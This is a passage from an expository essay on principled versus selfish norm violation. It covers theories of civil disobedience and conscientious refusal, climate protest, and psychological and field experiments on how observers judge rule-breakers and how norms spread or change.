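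All four requirements help protesters persuade a majority that is willing to listen, but they do not fit every justified breach. Someone who hid a runaway slave from slave-catchers was clearly right to do so, yet she could not have given fair notice, and her act was not addressed to anyone. It was principled defiance but not civil disobedience.

### Refusal without protest

Rawls's conscientious refuser does not look for occasions to disobey and hopes none will arise. His examples include early Christians who would not perform the rites of the pagan state and Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute the flag. He also includes Thoreau, because Thoreau did not want his taxes to make him an agent of injustice, though Thoreau's appeal to his neighbours went further than that. Marshall Cohen's *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* (1970) gives the example of a doctor who secretly performs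 an illegal abortion out of duty to a patient. The doctor can achieve her purpose even if nobody finds out.

Conscientious refusal needs a different justification because the refuser is not asking for a change in the law. Rawls does not require her to try legal methods first. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners need not obey while he waits for an appeal. Rawls thinks a citizen may even have a duty to refuse to serve in a war if its aims are dubious enough and criminal orders are likely enough. But a refuser's reasons may be religious ones that most other citizens do not share, and Rawls denies that the law must always give way to conscience, since a state does not have to allow human sacrifice even when a religion requires it.

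### Whether there is a right to disobey

A person may act rightly in breaking a law without having a right to break it. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin gives the example of a captured enemy soldier, who does nothing wrong by trying to escape. Neither do his guards by stopping him. If a person has a right in the strong sense, however, others would wrong her by interfering, even if she were using the right badly.

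Dworkin argues that citizens have a strong right to disobey any law that violates their rights against the government. If people have a moral right to speak freely, the government cannot remove that right by passing a statute and punishing those who break it. Dworkin calls the idea of a right to conscience a "red herring" here. Conscience may determine whether a person acts wrongly in breaking the law, but her strong rights do not depend on it.

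Dworkin also defended disobedience to laws whose constitutionality is uncertain. During the Vietnam War, many draft resisters thought conscription for that war was unconstitutional. People who act on their own reasonable reading of the law give courts test cases that can settle such doubts. In *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience*, Dworkin concluded that changing the law or adjusting sentences might be better than simply prosecuting the resisters. This argument supports disobedience only while the law is in doubt, whereas King would have opposed segregation even if every court had upheld it.

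Raz agreed that people can have a right to do what they should not do. For that reason, he denied that citizens of liberal states have a right to civil disobedience. Such a right would protect people with bad causes as well as good ones, and a liberal state already gives everyone adequate legal ways to take part in politics. In an illiberal state, people who lack those ways may claim them by breaking the law. Raz still thought that the cause behind an individual act of disobedience could justify it in a liberal state.

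Raz's argument depends on legal participation being adequate. Bertrand Russell complained that the people who controlled the media gave unpopular views little chance of a hearing unless their supporters did something sensational. *A Right to Break the Law?* (2023) defends Raz's reasoning, but only for civil disobedience that aims to oppose egregious injustice. It argues that citizens of liberal states can have a moral right to civil disobedience that aims to expose and counterbalance failures of democracy.

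Brownlee bases the right to civil disobedience on sincere conviction instead of political participation. She objects that Lefkowitz's argument covers only people on the losing side. Suppose most voters support legal abortion, and a well-organised minority is persuading politicians to restrict it. Someone who defends the existing law has not lost a vote, so on Lefkowitz's account she seems to have no such right. Brownlee would give it to both her and her opponents.

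Unusually, Brownlee thinks civil disobedience has a better claim to legal protection than private refusal. Many legal systems do the opposite, exempting pacifists from military service while prosecuting protesters. Brownlee argues that people who sincerely believe something is seriously wrong will judge others by the same standard, accept the risks of acting openly on their belief and try to discuss it with others. A person who avoids notice gives less evidence of such a conviction. Brownlee would let civil disobedients plead in court that deep conviction excuses them and, in some cases, that a threat to basic needs justified what they did.

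The argument works well against someone who wants an exemption without explaining herself. It is less fair to people for whom speaking is dangerous, or whose religion tells them to live quietly and leave others alone, so that their silence may be part of what they believe. Cohen's doctor would also put her patient at risk by announcing the abortion. An exemption for a pacifist usually burdens other people little, whereas a right to block a road burdens everyone behind the blockade.

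Brownlee's right would protect protesters from any legal penalty unless a weightier consideration overrode it. *In Defense of Penalizing (but Not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* (Lefkowitz 2018) argues that the state may impose a burden on protesters, such as a fine, as long as it does not condemn them. Brownlee doubts that anyone in a courtroom would notice the difference between such a penalty and a punishment.

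### Uncivil disobedience and duties to resist

Candice Delmas objects to stretching the term "civil" to cover every protest a theorist approves of. She prefers to call some acts uncivil and then ask whether they were justified. By "uncivil" she means principled disobedience that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. Her *Uncivil Disobedience* begins with the suffragettes, who smashed shop windows, cut telegraph wires and burned post boxes to win the vote. A Crooked Timber review of her book, *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), adds that the standard account treats the civil rights movement's tactical choices as moral principles.

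Delmas also argues that resisting injustice can be a duty. She starts from the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law. If fairness forbids people to take the benefits of cooperation without doing their share, it also gives them reason not to support a scheme that exploits others. If people must help strangers in serious danger when they can do so without unreasonable risk or hardship, they may have to hide a refugee whom the law tells them to report. Anyone who uses these principles to defend obedience must therefore consider whether they sometimes require disobedience. The argument does not settle how much each person must risk, and the duty does not require any particular method, so a person might fulfil it by paying a protester's bail.

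Covert and violent acts need a stronger case than open and peaceful ones. If the suffragettes had been wrong about votes for women, the people whose windows they broke would have suffered for nothing. Since the suffragettes were right, the remaining questions are whether the damage was necessary and whether it fell on people who had done little to deserve it.

### Climate protest

Environmental groups have blocked roads to protest governments' failure to limit climate change. According to the St. Gallen Symposium's *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?*, some activists say they must break the law to avoid being guilty of a bigger crime, since future generations face heatwaves, floods and rising seas.

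The climate protesters' defence resembles that of the man who sped to the hospital. However, he could expect speeding to save his passenger, whereas blocking one road does not measurably lower global temperatures. The protesters therefore have to justify the blockade as an appeal to voters and governments, and its value depends partly on whether such appeals work.

Rawls's theory supports climate protesters only in part. Climate policy involves the kind of forecasts and economic choices that he wanted to leave to ordinary politics. But children and people not yet born cannot vote on policies that may do them great harm, so the protesters have a stronger case under King's second test. Delay also does more harm here than in most disputes, because the warming from past emissions lasts for centuries.

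Their case is weakest in its choice of target, because the people stuck in their cars did not set the policy, and an ambulance may be stuck with them. Rawls said that any justification must take into account injury to innocent third parties. Protesters can meet part of this objection by leaving a lane open for emergencies, or by blocking the entrance to a ministry instead of a motorway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the British government sought new police powers against the group Extinction Rebellion.

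Climate protesters have strong scientific evidence for the danger of climate change. But many people who broke public health rules during the coronavirus pandemic also believed they were resisting a grave wrong.

### Two clerks and the mistaken conscience

Dworkin noticed that both political camps of his day were inconsistent about conscience. Conservatives wanted the state to prosecute sincere draft resisters, while liberals wanted it to enforce desegregation against Southern school officials who were just as sincere. Marriage law provides a more closely matched pair of cases. Suppose one state forbids same-sex couples to marry, and a clerk who thinks this unjust issues them licences anyway. Another state allows them to marry, and a clerk who thinks such marriages wrong refuses to issue licences. Both clerks have thought hard about it, announce what they are doing, use no violence and accept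 whatever penalty follows.

If sincerity or manner were enough, both clerks would be justified, and so would an official who openly and sincerely refused a licence to an interracial couple. Any difference in justification must therefore come from the content of their views. The issuing clerk can be justified only if the ban is unjust, and the refusing clerk only if it is unjust to make her issue the licence.

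King's first test seems to favour the issuing clerk, because the majority denies gay couples something it allows itself. Defenders of such bans replied that the law treated everyone alike, since nobody could marry a person of the same sex. Virginia had defended its ban on interracial marriage in the same way, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument in the Lovings' case. So King's test works only once people have decided which description of the law matters. The issuing clerk has the better argument here, because the ban keeps gay people from marrying anyone they would want to marry, while other people's weddings leave the refusing clerk free to live as she did before.

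The refusing clerk may claim conscientious refusal, saying that she objects only to taking part herself. Her office could accommodate her by having a colleague issue the licence promptly. Her claim would not justify ordering the whole office to turn couples away, because that would use public power to deny them a legal right. Stepping aside would not resolve the issuing clerk's objection, because the ban would remain. But she too exercises a power that the law has not given her. If a court later declares the licences void, couples who relied on them may lose benefits or a home.

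Telling people to break only unjust laws will move both clerks to act, because each believes that her own view is the just one. When critics asked who decides when disobedience is justified, Rawls answered that each citizen must decide for herself, based on the principles of justice behind the constitution and not her own interests. A citizen who does this and gets it wrong has still acted conscientiously, and "has not done as he pleased". Her conscientiousness may excuse her, especially if she has listened to the people her act would harm, but it does not justify the act.

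Bernard Gert's test can reduce such errors. It involves considering what would happen if everyone knew that a kind of violation was allowed. Public permission for officials to break any marriage law they sincerely think unjust would cover both clerks, and impartial people would have good reason to reject it. They might accept permission to break only laws that deny one group a basic liberty everyone else has. The refusing clerk could still try to use this permission by calling the marriage law an attack on her religious liberty, but she would have to explain why having a colleague sign instead would not solve the problem.

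Always obeying the law can also lead to error. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, it would have led officials in the northern United States to send escaped people back to slavery. Some of them no doubt believed in good conscience that they had to enforce the law.

People who break a norm may be mistaken about their cause, so how they break it matters, even though the manner can't make an unjust cause just. If they act openly, others can answer their reasons, and if they act peacefully, others can usually repair the damage. A clerk who announces what she is doing lets a court correct her within days. These are better grounds for Rawls's requirements of openness and nonviolence than the need to prove sincerity, and they also show when people may set the requirements aside. Someone hiding a runaway slave, for example, could not submit her judgement to public correction without handing him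 over.

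## How selfish violation differs from principled defiance

Someone who hides a runaway slave and someone who hides stolen silver both break the law in secret, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish principled defiance from selfish violation. The two differ in what they want other people to do. The thief wants others to respect property, because otherwise he can't keep the silver. The person hiding the slave would be glad if everyone else defied the slave-catchers too.

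### What the violator needs from everyone else

In December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Suppose a man had boarded the same bus without paying. Both would have broken a rule about bus travel, and both stood to gain from it, since she wanted to keep her seat and he wanted to keep his money.

The man is a free rider who benefits from other people's compliance without contributing to it. Suppose a ride is worth 5 to each passenger and a ticket costs 2. If everybody pays, each passenger comes out 3 ahead. If he alone doesn't pay, he comes out 5 ahead. If nobody pays, the company stops running buses and everyone gets 0. So he prefers having a norm of paying to having none, as long as other people follow it. Parks got no such advantage from other people's obedience. While most Black passengers gave up their seats,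 the driver could call the police on the one who didn't. If all of them had refused, the company could hardly have enforced the rule, and she would have had what she wanted.

A principled violator can still want to keep the norm. The man who sped to the hospital wanted to keep the speed limit, but he would have let anyone in his position break it. The fare-dodger can't consistently want to keep the fare and let anyone in his position skip it, because every passenger who would like to save the money is in his position.

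The same act can have either structure. Some people refuse to pay fares because they think taxes should keep the buses running instead, and they would be pleased if all the other passengers refused too. Some selfish violators, meanwhile, are not free riders. A man who smokes cannabis at home for pleasure, where the law forbids it, gains nothing from other people's abstinence and wouldn't mind if they all took it up. He is selfish only in the sense that he acts for his own enjoyment and has no wish to change the law. A selfish fare-dodger, by contrast, wrongs the passengers who pay for his ride. Much of what people dislike about selfish violation is this unfairness, which is absent when the violator doesn't benefit from other people's compliance.

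### Why people break norms

Private gain and principle are only two of many reasons for breaking a norm. In his paper for the workshop volume edited by Noriega and Sensoy, Castelfranchi separates people who don't realise they are violating a norm from those who do, and then asks whether the knowing violators want to weaken it. The table lists the main motives he identifies, though only some of the examples are his.

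| Motive | Example | Does the violator aim to weaken the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A guest parks a second car in a courtyard where residents keep to one each | No |
| Conflict with another goal | A commuter skips the ticket queue to catch her train | No |
| Conflict with another norm | A man burps at a drinking evening because his friends expect it, against his upbringing | No |
| Expecting no sanction | A passenger who has never met an inspector rides free | No |
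| Indifference to sanction | A traveller shouts into his phone among strangers he will never meet again | Usually not |
| Testing whether the norm exists | A new employee wears jeans to see whether anyone objects | No |
| Changing the norm | Gandhi tears up the document that Indians had to carry | Yes |
| Asserting an identity | Punks dress to shock; marchers at Gay Pride demand respect | Yes, for different ends |
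| Seeking notice | A woman wears one of the first bikinis on a beach | Not necessarily |
| Attacking the authority as such | A child rejects whatever his parents ask | Yes, but any norm will do |

Ignorance also covers people who have forgotten the norm or wrongly think it doesn't apply to them. Someone who knows the norm may dispute that it covers her case, or find she has no way to comply. Castelfranchi distinguishes two ways of asserting an identity. Punks want to show that they don't belong to the group whose values they offend, while Pride marchers want the group to change its values so that they can belong.

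It is doubtful that he classifies people who break a norm to get attention correctly. He groups them with those who want to break the norm down, but also says that they may start a fashion without meaning to. A woman who wears a bikini to stand out would even have reason to hope that others don't copy her, which makes her more like the fare-dodger than like Gandhi.

Wanting to change a norm also does not by itself make a violator principled. A landlord might openly charge more than the legal rent to help get rent control repealed, simply because repeal would make him richer. And a person can act on principle without wanting to change anything, as a conscientious refuser may. So whether a violator wants the norm to change is a separate question from whether she acts on grounds she would accept from other people.

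### Nonconformists, parasites and insurrectionaries

The American sociologist Robert Merton combined these two questions in the 1960s when he contrasted nonconformist with aberrant behaviour. In his account, nonconformists dissent in public, deny that the norm is legitimate and try to replace it. They appeal to a higher value, and even their opponents may reluctantly admit that nonconformists are not acting out of self-interest. Aberrant violators hide what they do. They accept that the norm is legitimate, want only to escape the penalty, and propose no replacement.

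Parks and the fare-dodger fit this contrast on every point, but many other people fit it only in part. The landlord acts as publicly as any nonconformist and wants a new rule, but for his own benefit. Someone who hides fugitives conceals her conduct and tries to escape the penalty, yet she rejects the law on moral grounds. Merton describes two common combinations of features but gives no reason why the features must go together.

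In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen try to explain how institutions such as the British House of Lords change slowly over centuries. They classify the people who bring about change by whether they follow an institution's rules and whether they want the institution to last. Insurrectionaries break the rules and want to get rid of the institution. Subversives also want to get rid of it, but they follow its rules while they wait for a chance. Symbionts break the rules but want to keep the institution. Opportunists have no settled view about whether it should last and use whatever openings it offers.

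Symbionts, who break an institution's rules but want it to survive, are either parasites or mutualists. A parasite exploits the institution for private gain, as a fare-dodger does with a bus company. A mutualist breaks the letter of a rule to serve its spirit, as a railway shunter does by standing between moving wagons to assemble a train. Parasites may still help to destroy the institution, because enough unpaid fares will bankrupt the bus company.

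This classification concerns change and has no moral content. Parks was an insurrectionary towards segregated seating, and so is a man who joins a mob to overthrow an elected parliament. A subversive may be a civil servant who patiently works to end an unjust policy, or one who does the same to end free elections. Mahoney and Thelen's types help predict what will happen to an institution, but an observer has to look at a violator's reasons to know whether she is principled.

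### Goodin's test for states

A lawbreaker's reasons are hard to see from outside, so people look for outward signs of principle. Customary international law consists of practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required, and no parliament can amend it. In *Toward an International Rule of Law*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2005) argues that a state can propose an amendment only by breaking the existing rule, so a state with a better rule in mind at first looks exactly like one that simply ignores the law. He would distinguish them by the standards people apply to civil disobedience. The state trying to change the law must break it openly, accept the legal consequences, and be prepared to have others apply the same rules to it as to everyone else.

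In March 1995, a Canadian patrol seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters off Newfoundland. Canada said it was protecting fish stocks from collapse, and it acted openly, publicising the seizure. But the year before, it had excluded disputes of this kind from the cases it would let the International Court of Justice hear, and when Spain sued, the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Canada therefore failed the requirement to accept the consequences. To meet the third requirement, Canada would have had to accept that other coastal states could seize its trawlers on the same grounds.

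The test works best between states of similar strength. A powerful state can easily "accept the consequences" if nobody dares to impose any, and it can offer every other state the same freedom to send warships across the world, knowing that few have the ships. A state that demands an exception for itself alone would still fail Goodin's conditions.

### Openness and the show-off

Individuals can also pass each of these tests without having a principle. A show-off breaks norms openly because he wants an audience, and he may well benefit from one. *Breaking the rules to rise to power* (van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people who violated norms looked more powerful to others. The violators took coffee from someone else's supply, broke bookkeeping rules, dropped cigarette ash on the floor or put their feet on a table. *The social dynamics of breaking the rules* (van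 Kleef, Wanders and colleagues, 2015), a review, adds that observers gave higher status to someone who wore a red tie to a black-tie event, though the effect was weaker when he seemed to have done it by mistake. Observers apparently reason that a person who ignores a rule on purpose must be free to do as he likes.

A Dutch family that hid Jewish neighbours during the German occupation had to do it in secret to protect them, whereas a fare-dodger hides what he does only to save money. An anonymous whistleblower falls somewhere in between. She breaks her employer's confidentiality rule and hides her name, but she publishes the wrongdoing and the evidence for it, so other people can judge her reasons without knowing who she is.

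Openness therefore works better as a test of whether the violator could explain herself to the people her conduct affects, once it was safe to do so, than as a test of whether she acted in public. After the war, the Dutch family could tell the whole street what they had done. If the fare-dodger told the other passengers why he hadn't paid, they would resent having paid themselves.

### Accepting the penalty

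A person may accept a penalty just because it is cheap. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra care. Castelfranchi cites this result and observes that people come to think of a fine as a tax, which makes the violation morally easier. A rich driver who parks wherever he likes and pays every ticket accepts the legal consequences, but he is not acting on principle.

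Susan B. Anthony voted in the American presidential election of 1872, when the law did not let women vote, and a court fined her 100 dollars. She told the judge that she would never pay a dollar of it, and she never did. She had acted openly, explained her reasons in lectures across the county and wanted every woman to have the same right. She also thought the fine unjust, so her refusal to pay it is no reason to doubt her sincerity.

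Someone who breaks a norm to look powerful gains much less if he is punished. In *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others*, Wanders, Homan and colleagues (2021) gave 203 people in Germany one of four stories about a train traveller. He had either bought a snack instead of a ticket and lied to the inspector, or bought a ticket and couldn't find it. The inspector then either fined him or let the matter drop. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fare-dodger's power at 5.61 on average if he got away with it and at 3.83 if he was fined.

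But the rating of the honest traveller who had lost his ticket fell almost as far as the show-offs', from 5.27 to 3.73. In this experiment, being at the mercy of an inspector made anyone look weak, and the participants took little account of what the traveller had done. Wanders and colleagues also described only travellers who tried to avoid the fine. Someone who asks for the penalty, as Gandhi did at his trial in 1922, might make quite a different impression.

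### Generality, cost and consistency

Generality comes closest to defining principled defiance, since a violator who would not let others break the norm for the same reasons has no principle in the relevant sense. But a selfish person can pass this test if a general permission suits him. For example, the owner of the heaviest car in town may sincerely want to abolish all speed limits because he expects to fare best in a collision. His proposal formally treats everyone alike, but other people would bear most of the risk.

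Principled people sometimes act on grounds that look too narrow to be general. In Sophocles' play, Antigone buries her brother against the king's order. She says she would not have done it for a husband or a child, because she could have found another husband or had another child, but her parents are dead and she can never have another brother. Her reason can still be a principle, even though it applies to few people, because she could consistently grant the same permission to every woman in her situation.

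A person can also benefit from a reform and still defy the old rule on principle. Anthony wanted the vote for herself and other women, and Parks had to ride the buses she helped desegregate. The people an unjust rule harms usually have the most to gain from its repeal. If that gain discredited them, only people the rule didn't affect could object to it on principle.

Personal sacrifice is weaker evidence of principle than it seems. People admire those who suffer for a cause, but accepting a large sacrifice or risk shows only that someone wants something badly, not that her motive is unselfish. Young men who drive recklessly to impress their friends risk their lives, and burglars risk prison. Some whistleblowers, by contrast, profit from their disclosures. In large cases, the American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected as a result of their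 information. An accountant who reports a fraud may receive millions and still have acted because pensioners were losing their savings.

A more informative test is whether the violator would still break the norm without gaining from it. Passengers who refuse to pay fares in protest could put the same amount into a public fund, just as some pacifists who refuse to pay taxes for war give the money to charity. A fare-dodger has no reason to do this, because the aim was to keep the money.

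Consistency means holding to the same grounds even when they are inconvenient. A passenger who defied a rule against her own group but would obey a similar rule against another group has a grievance, perhaps a justified one, but she isn't acting on a principle of equal treatment. Yet a person can be consistent without any principle, like Castelfranchi's child who rejects every instruction from his parents, sensible or not. People with principles are also often inconsistent. Many whistleblowers took part in the wrongdoing for years before they reported it. Their earlier silence may make a listener suspicious, but people change their minds, and those who took part often know the most about what happened.

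Even unreliable marks of principled defiance can be useful together. Suppose that 100 people refuse to pay a fare, 10 of them on principle. Of these 10, 6 refuse openly, and 9 of the other 90 do too, because they enjoy the attention. Openness alone picks out 15 people, of whom only 6, or 40 per cent, are principled. Now suppose that 5 of those 6 pay the fare into a public fund, as does 1 of the 9 who enjoy the attention. The two marks together pick out 6 people, of whom 5 are principled. But they miss the other half of the principled group, including everyone who had a good reason to stay hidden. That is acceptable when a court is deciding whom to treat leniently after a protest about bus fares, but it would be absurd to apply the same marks to people who hid refugees, since they had to act in secret.

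### Whom observers reward

Ordinary observers seem to distinguish between violators who help others and those who help themselves. Van Kleef and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *Prosocial norm violations fuel power affordance* (2012). In the first, participants read about someone on a bus who tilted a chair although this was forbidden. Participants gave the violator more power than someone who obeyed, but only if tilting the chair gave another person more leg room.

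The second experiment, described in Lobo (2021), *Studying Responses to Norm Violations Using Computer Games*, used four versions of a film in which a man in a waiting room gets up and closes a window. In two versions, the window had a "Do not touch" sign, so closing it broke a rule. The two other people in the room were either cold, and glad to have the window shut, or already sweating. Breaking the rule again raised the power that participants would give the man only when it helped the others. Participants saw him as most socially engaged when he broke the rule and helped the others, and this perception statistically accounted for the effect.

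In the third experiment, which took place face to face, an actor working for the researchers either stole coffee from the experimenter's desk or took it when the experimenter offered. Participants gave the actor more power for stealing the coffee than for accepting it only if he also poured them a cup. Van Kleef and colleagues call this a "Robin-Hood effect" in their review and point out that it concerns power that people actually grant. Selfish violators may look powerful, but people are not necessarily willing to put them in charge.

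These results show that people care who benefits from a violation, but not that they recognise principle. The coffee thief stated no value and didn't ask for the rules about coffee to change. He gave the experimenter's coffee to the person who judged him. A politician who breaks the law to give other people's money to his supporters would have the same appeal.

Lobo tried to reproduce the general link between violation and power in a computer game. Players sheltered from infected humans in a bar, gathered supplies, and either shared them or kept them. Twenty participants each led a group containing one player who followed the norm of sharing and one who broke it, both acting on Lobo's instructions. Only 7 of the 20 (35 per cent) chose the violator as the next leader. Lobo thinks the violator was too selfish for a fair comparison. That would fit the earlier finding that selfish violators don't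 gain power, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. If all 20 had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time.

Observers also favour violators who are loyal to the observers' own group. In one of five studies in *Rebels with a cause?* (van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues, 2023), a student at a graduation ceremony faced conflicting dress codes from the university and a student fraternity or sorority. Participants estimated how far the fraternity or sorority's members would support the student as a leader. The average was 5.61 out of 7 for a student who broke the university's code to follow the group's, and 3.40 for one who did the reverse. Participants also expected the student who broke the university's code to get more support than one who satisfied both codes.

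In another of these studies, 182 people read about an employee who broke a company rule by putting his team's logo on a report and leaving out the company's. Some participants learned that a report had room for only one logo, so he had to choose between the team's rule and the company's. Others learned that there was room for both. Participants then picked four tasks for him from a list of leaders' and subordinates' tasks. On average, they gave him 3.10 leaders' tasks if he had been forced to choose and 2.68 if he had not. They evidently considered why he broke the rule and gave him some credit for having a reason, though the difference is modest and only a team logo was at stake.

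Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that people such as gang members and rioters may deliberately break the wider community's norms to prove their loyalty to a smaller group, especially when ranks within that group are shifting. A gang member who attacks a police officer acts openly, takes a serious risk and earns the respect of people he cares about, but he may do all of it to get promoted. His friends would find it hard to tell whether he acted on principle.

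An observer's rank also affects how they respond to a norm violator. *How norm violations shape social hierarchies* combined 14 studies with 1,704 participants and found that higher-ranking people gave violators less power than lower-ranking people did. This held when rank came from lasting characteristics, such as social class, but not when experimenters assigned it temporarily. The researchers suggest that people near the top want to preserve the hierarchy. If so, people's impressions of a protester depend partly on what they have to lose, and neither a gang's admiration nor a judge's distaste is good evidence about her motives.

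### Injustice as an alibi

Violators also have to judge themselves, and they have an interest in the result. Castelfranchi thinks people have a real sense of justice, which can make them proud of breaking an unfair norm even when they would lose nothing by obeying it. But he adds that the sense of injustice is sometimes "just a convenient alibi" for doing what one wanted to do anyway. People offer this alibi to themselves as well as to others, and he compares it to how they use talk of injustice to hide envy.

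Experiments suggest that people need little to justify acting selfishly. In a 1997 study by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants could give the more attractive of two tasks to themselves or to someone else. They could toss a coin to make the choice fair, and about half did. Around nine out of ten of those who tossed it still ended up with the attractive task, when a fair coin would have given it to about five. They wanted to have used a fair procedure without having to accept its result.

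Shaul Shalvi and colleagues found something similar in 2011 with dice that only the participant could see. They asked people to report their first roll and paid them according to the number they reported. Some could roll again, supposedly just to check that the die was fair, and they reported higher numbers than those who had rolled only once. Seeing a better number on a later roll seems to have made it easier for people to report that number as their first, although this was no more honest than inventing one.

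The same thing may happen with convictions about norms. Surveys find that drivers who think traffic rules are inadequate break them more often. Van Kleef and colleagues point out that people may break rules they think are pointless, or they may decide a rule is pointless because they have broken it and want to go on thinking well of themselves. So if a driver has broken the speed limit every morning for ten years, his belief that the limit is too low is weak evidence that it is, even if he is sincere.

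Motives are usually mixed. Thoreau refused the poll tax on principle, but he also kept the money. One test is whether the principle would have been enough to motivate the violation without the gain, or the gain without the principle. Often either would have been enough, and the violator herself may not know. Requiring principled violators to have no other motive would be too strict, since few would qualify and those who did would rarely be the people the norm harms. A fairer test is whether the principle limits what they do. A protester who refuses to pay fares because the poor can't afford them should stop refusing once the company makes travel free for the poor, even if she still has to pay.

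A person's motive also does not settle whether the act was right. In the Second World War, some guides charged refugees for leading them over the Pyrenees into Spain. A guide who did it only for the money still saved lives, and his motive did not make the border law he broke any more just. The refugees were right to go with him. He deserves less admiration than a guide who worked for nothing, and he was more dangerous to rely on, because the police might offer him more than the refugees could.

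An excuse that someone finds only after breaking a norm may still be true. For example, a man might stop paying his fare to save money, then later read that the company overcharges poor districts and repeat that claim in his defense. Anyone can check the claim. If it is true, the company should lower its fares, and he should still pay what he owes for the rides he took from the rich end of town.

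## What observers learn from a violation

A bus passenger who sees a man ride without a ticket rarely knows why. He may have forgotten his wallet, wanted to keep the money or objected to fares altogether. She has to guess, and her guess affects whether she still thinks passengers ought to pay and whether she buys a ticket herself. If she stops buying tickets, other passengers will guess at her reasons too.

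In the workshop volume that Noriega and Sensoy edited, Castelfranchi describes norm change as a cycle of this kind:

1. One person breaks a norm and another sees it.
2. The observer ascribes a reason to the violator.
3. She revises her beliefs about the norm.
4. She changes her own conduct.
5. Others see what she does and ascribe a reason to her.

He lists four conclusions that can lead an observer to break the norm herself:

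- It is unfair that he may ride free and she may not.
- Nobody has to pay on this line any more.
- Boarding without a ticket is now the right way to do it, perhaps because people pay when they get off.
- He is right to refuse, and brave.

A passenger who resents the man for riding free still thinks people should pay. One who thinks the rule has lapsed may not object to it, and would pay again if an inspector told her it still held. A passenger who admires the man would be harder to persuade, because she no longer thinks fares are right.

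A single violation can start the cycle. A norm applies to a whole class of people, so observers treat a violator as an example of what people in that class do. Castelfranchi thinks a well-known violator has more influence than a stranger. If an inspector notices the violator and walks on, observers may conclude that the inspector is lazy, corrupt or privately opposed to the rule. A violator whose free ride goes well is also more likely to take another.

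The same cycle can strengthen a norm. Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte argue that people who obey a norm tend to start enforcing it, because they don't want others to escape a burden they bear themselves. They also tend to persuade themselves that a norm they happen to follow is sensible.

A group may prefer rules without exceptions because it is hard to tell why someone broke a rule. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, propose that rigid rules help people deal with uncertainty about why someone failed to cooperate. If a bus company excuses everyone who has forgotten a wallet, cheats will claim to have forgotten theirs. If it allows no excuses, everyone knows that travelling without a ticket is a violation.

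### Which beliefs have to change

Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, put the influences on a person's conduct into one formula:

u = π − A₁(x − y)² − A₂(x − ỹ)² − A₃(x − x̃)² − A₄(x − G)²

For a driver choosing her speed, the symbols mean:

- u is her overall satisfaction, x is the speed she chooses, and π is her material gain from it.
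- y is the speed she personally thinks right.
- ỹ is her normative expectation, the speed she believes other drivers think right.
- x̃ is her empirical expectation, the speed she believes others drive.
- G is the official limit.
- A₁ to A₄ measure how much she minds departing from each of these.

She picks the speed that makes u as large as possible. In an invented example, she would do 70 if she cared only about time, loses (x − 70)² by driving at speed x instead, and gives all four weights the value 1. Her best speed is then the average of 70, y, ỹ, x̃ and G. If all drivers are like her and think 50 is right, traffic settles at 55, because the average of 70, 50, 50, 55 and 50 is 55. The table shows what happens if every driver then changes in the way described.

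| What changes | Speed at once | Speed once drivers have adjusted to one another |
|---|---|---|
| For one day, drivers expect others to do 65 | 57 | 55 |
| Drivers come to believe that others think 60 is right | 57 | 57.5 |
| They also come to think so themselves | 59 | 60 |
| They also stop caring about the official limit | 61.25 | 63.3 |

When drivers change only their beliefs about how fast others drive, they speed up a little, notice that nobody is really doing 65, and slow down again. The change lasts only if they revise their beliefs about what is right or about what others think is right. This result depends on the model's assumptions. In models with a tipping point, copying alone can make the change last.

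The last row goes beyond the model, because Alger and colleagues treat the weights as fixed for each person. Castelfranchi thinks people can lose respect for an authority, and he describes how this loss reinforces itself. A driver decides that the town sets its speed limits to raise money from fines, so she stops obeying them. The more often she speeds, the surer she feels of her right to do so. Other drivers see her and conclude that the town deserves less respect, or that it can't punish anyone. They speed too, which confirms her opinion. Her distrust of the town gives her a reason to ignore all its limits, which she wouldn't have if she merely thought one of them was too low.

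### Graffiti, litter and theft

In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed the "broken windows" theory that visible disorder leads to more disorder and crime. New York's police acted on it in the 1990s. In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested the theory in six field experiments, at least some of them in Groningen, the Netherlands. The researchers planted evidence that people had broken one norm and secretly counted how many passers-by broke another.

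| Sign of an earlier violation | What passers-by could do | Did it without the sign | Did it with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti next to a notice forbidding it | Drop a flyer left on their bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a notice | Step through a forbidden gap to avoid a 200-metre detour | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Drop a flyer left on their car | 30% | 58% |
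| The sound of illegal fireworks | Drop a flyer left on their bicycle | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Steal an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a postbox | Steal the same envelope | 13% | 25% |

The people who dropped flyers had not seen anyone else drop one, so they were not copying others. Keizer and colleagues think that signs of inappropriate behaviour weaken an observer's wish to act appropriately, so that convenience and gain count for more. They doubt that people merely inferred they would escape punishment, because the Groningen police tolerate littering but not theft.

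The theft results are based on small numbers. At the clean postbox, 9 of 71 people stole, compared with 16 of 60 at the one with graffiti and 18 of 72 at the one with litter. The difference between the litter and clean conditions falls just short of statistical significance at the conventional 5 per cent level in an ordinary two-sided test.

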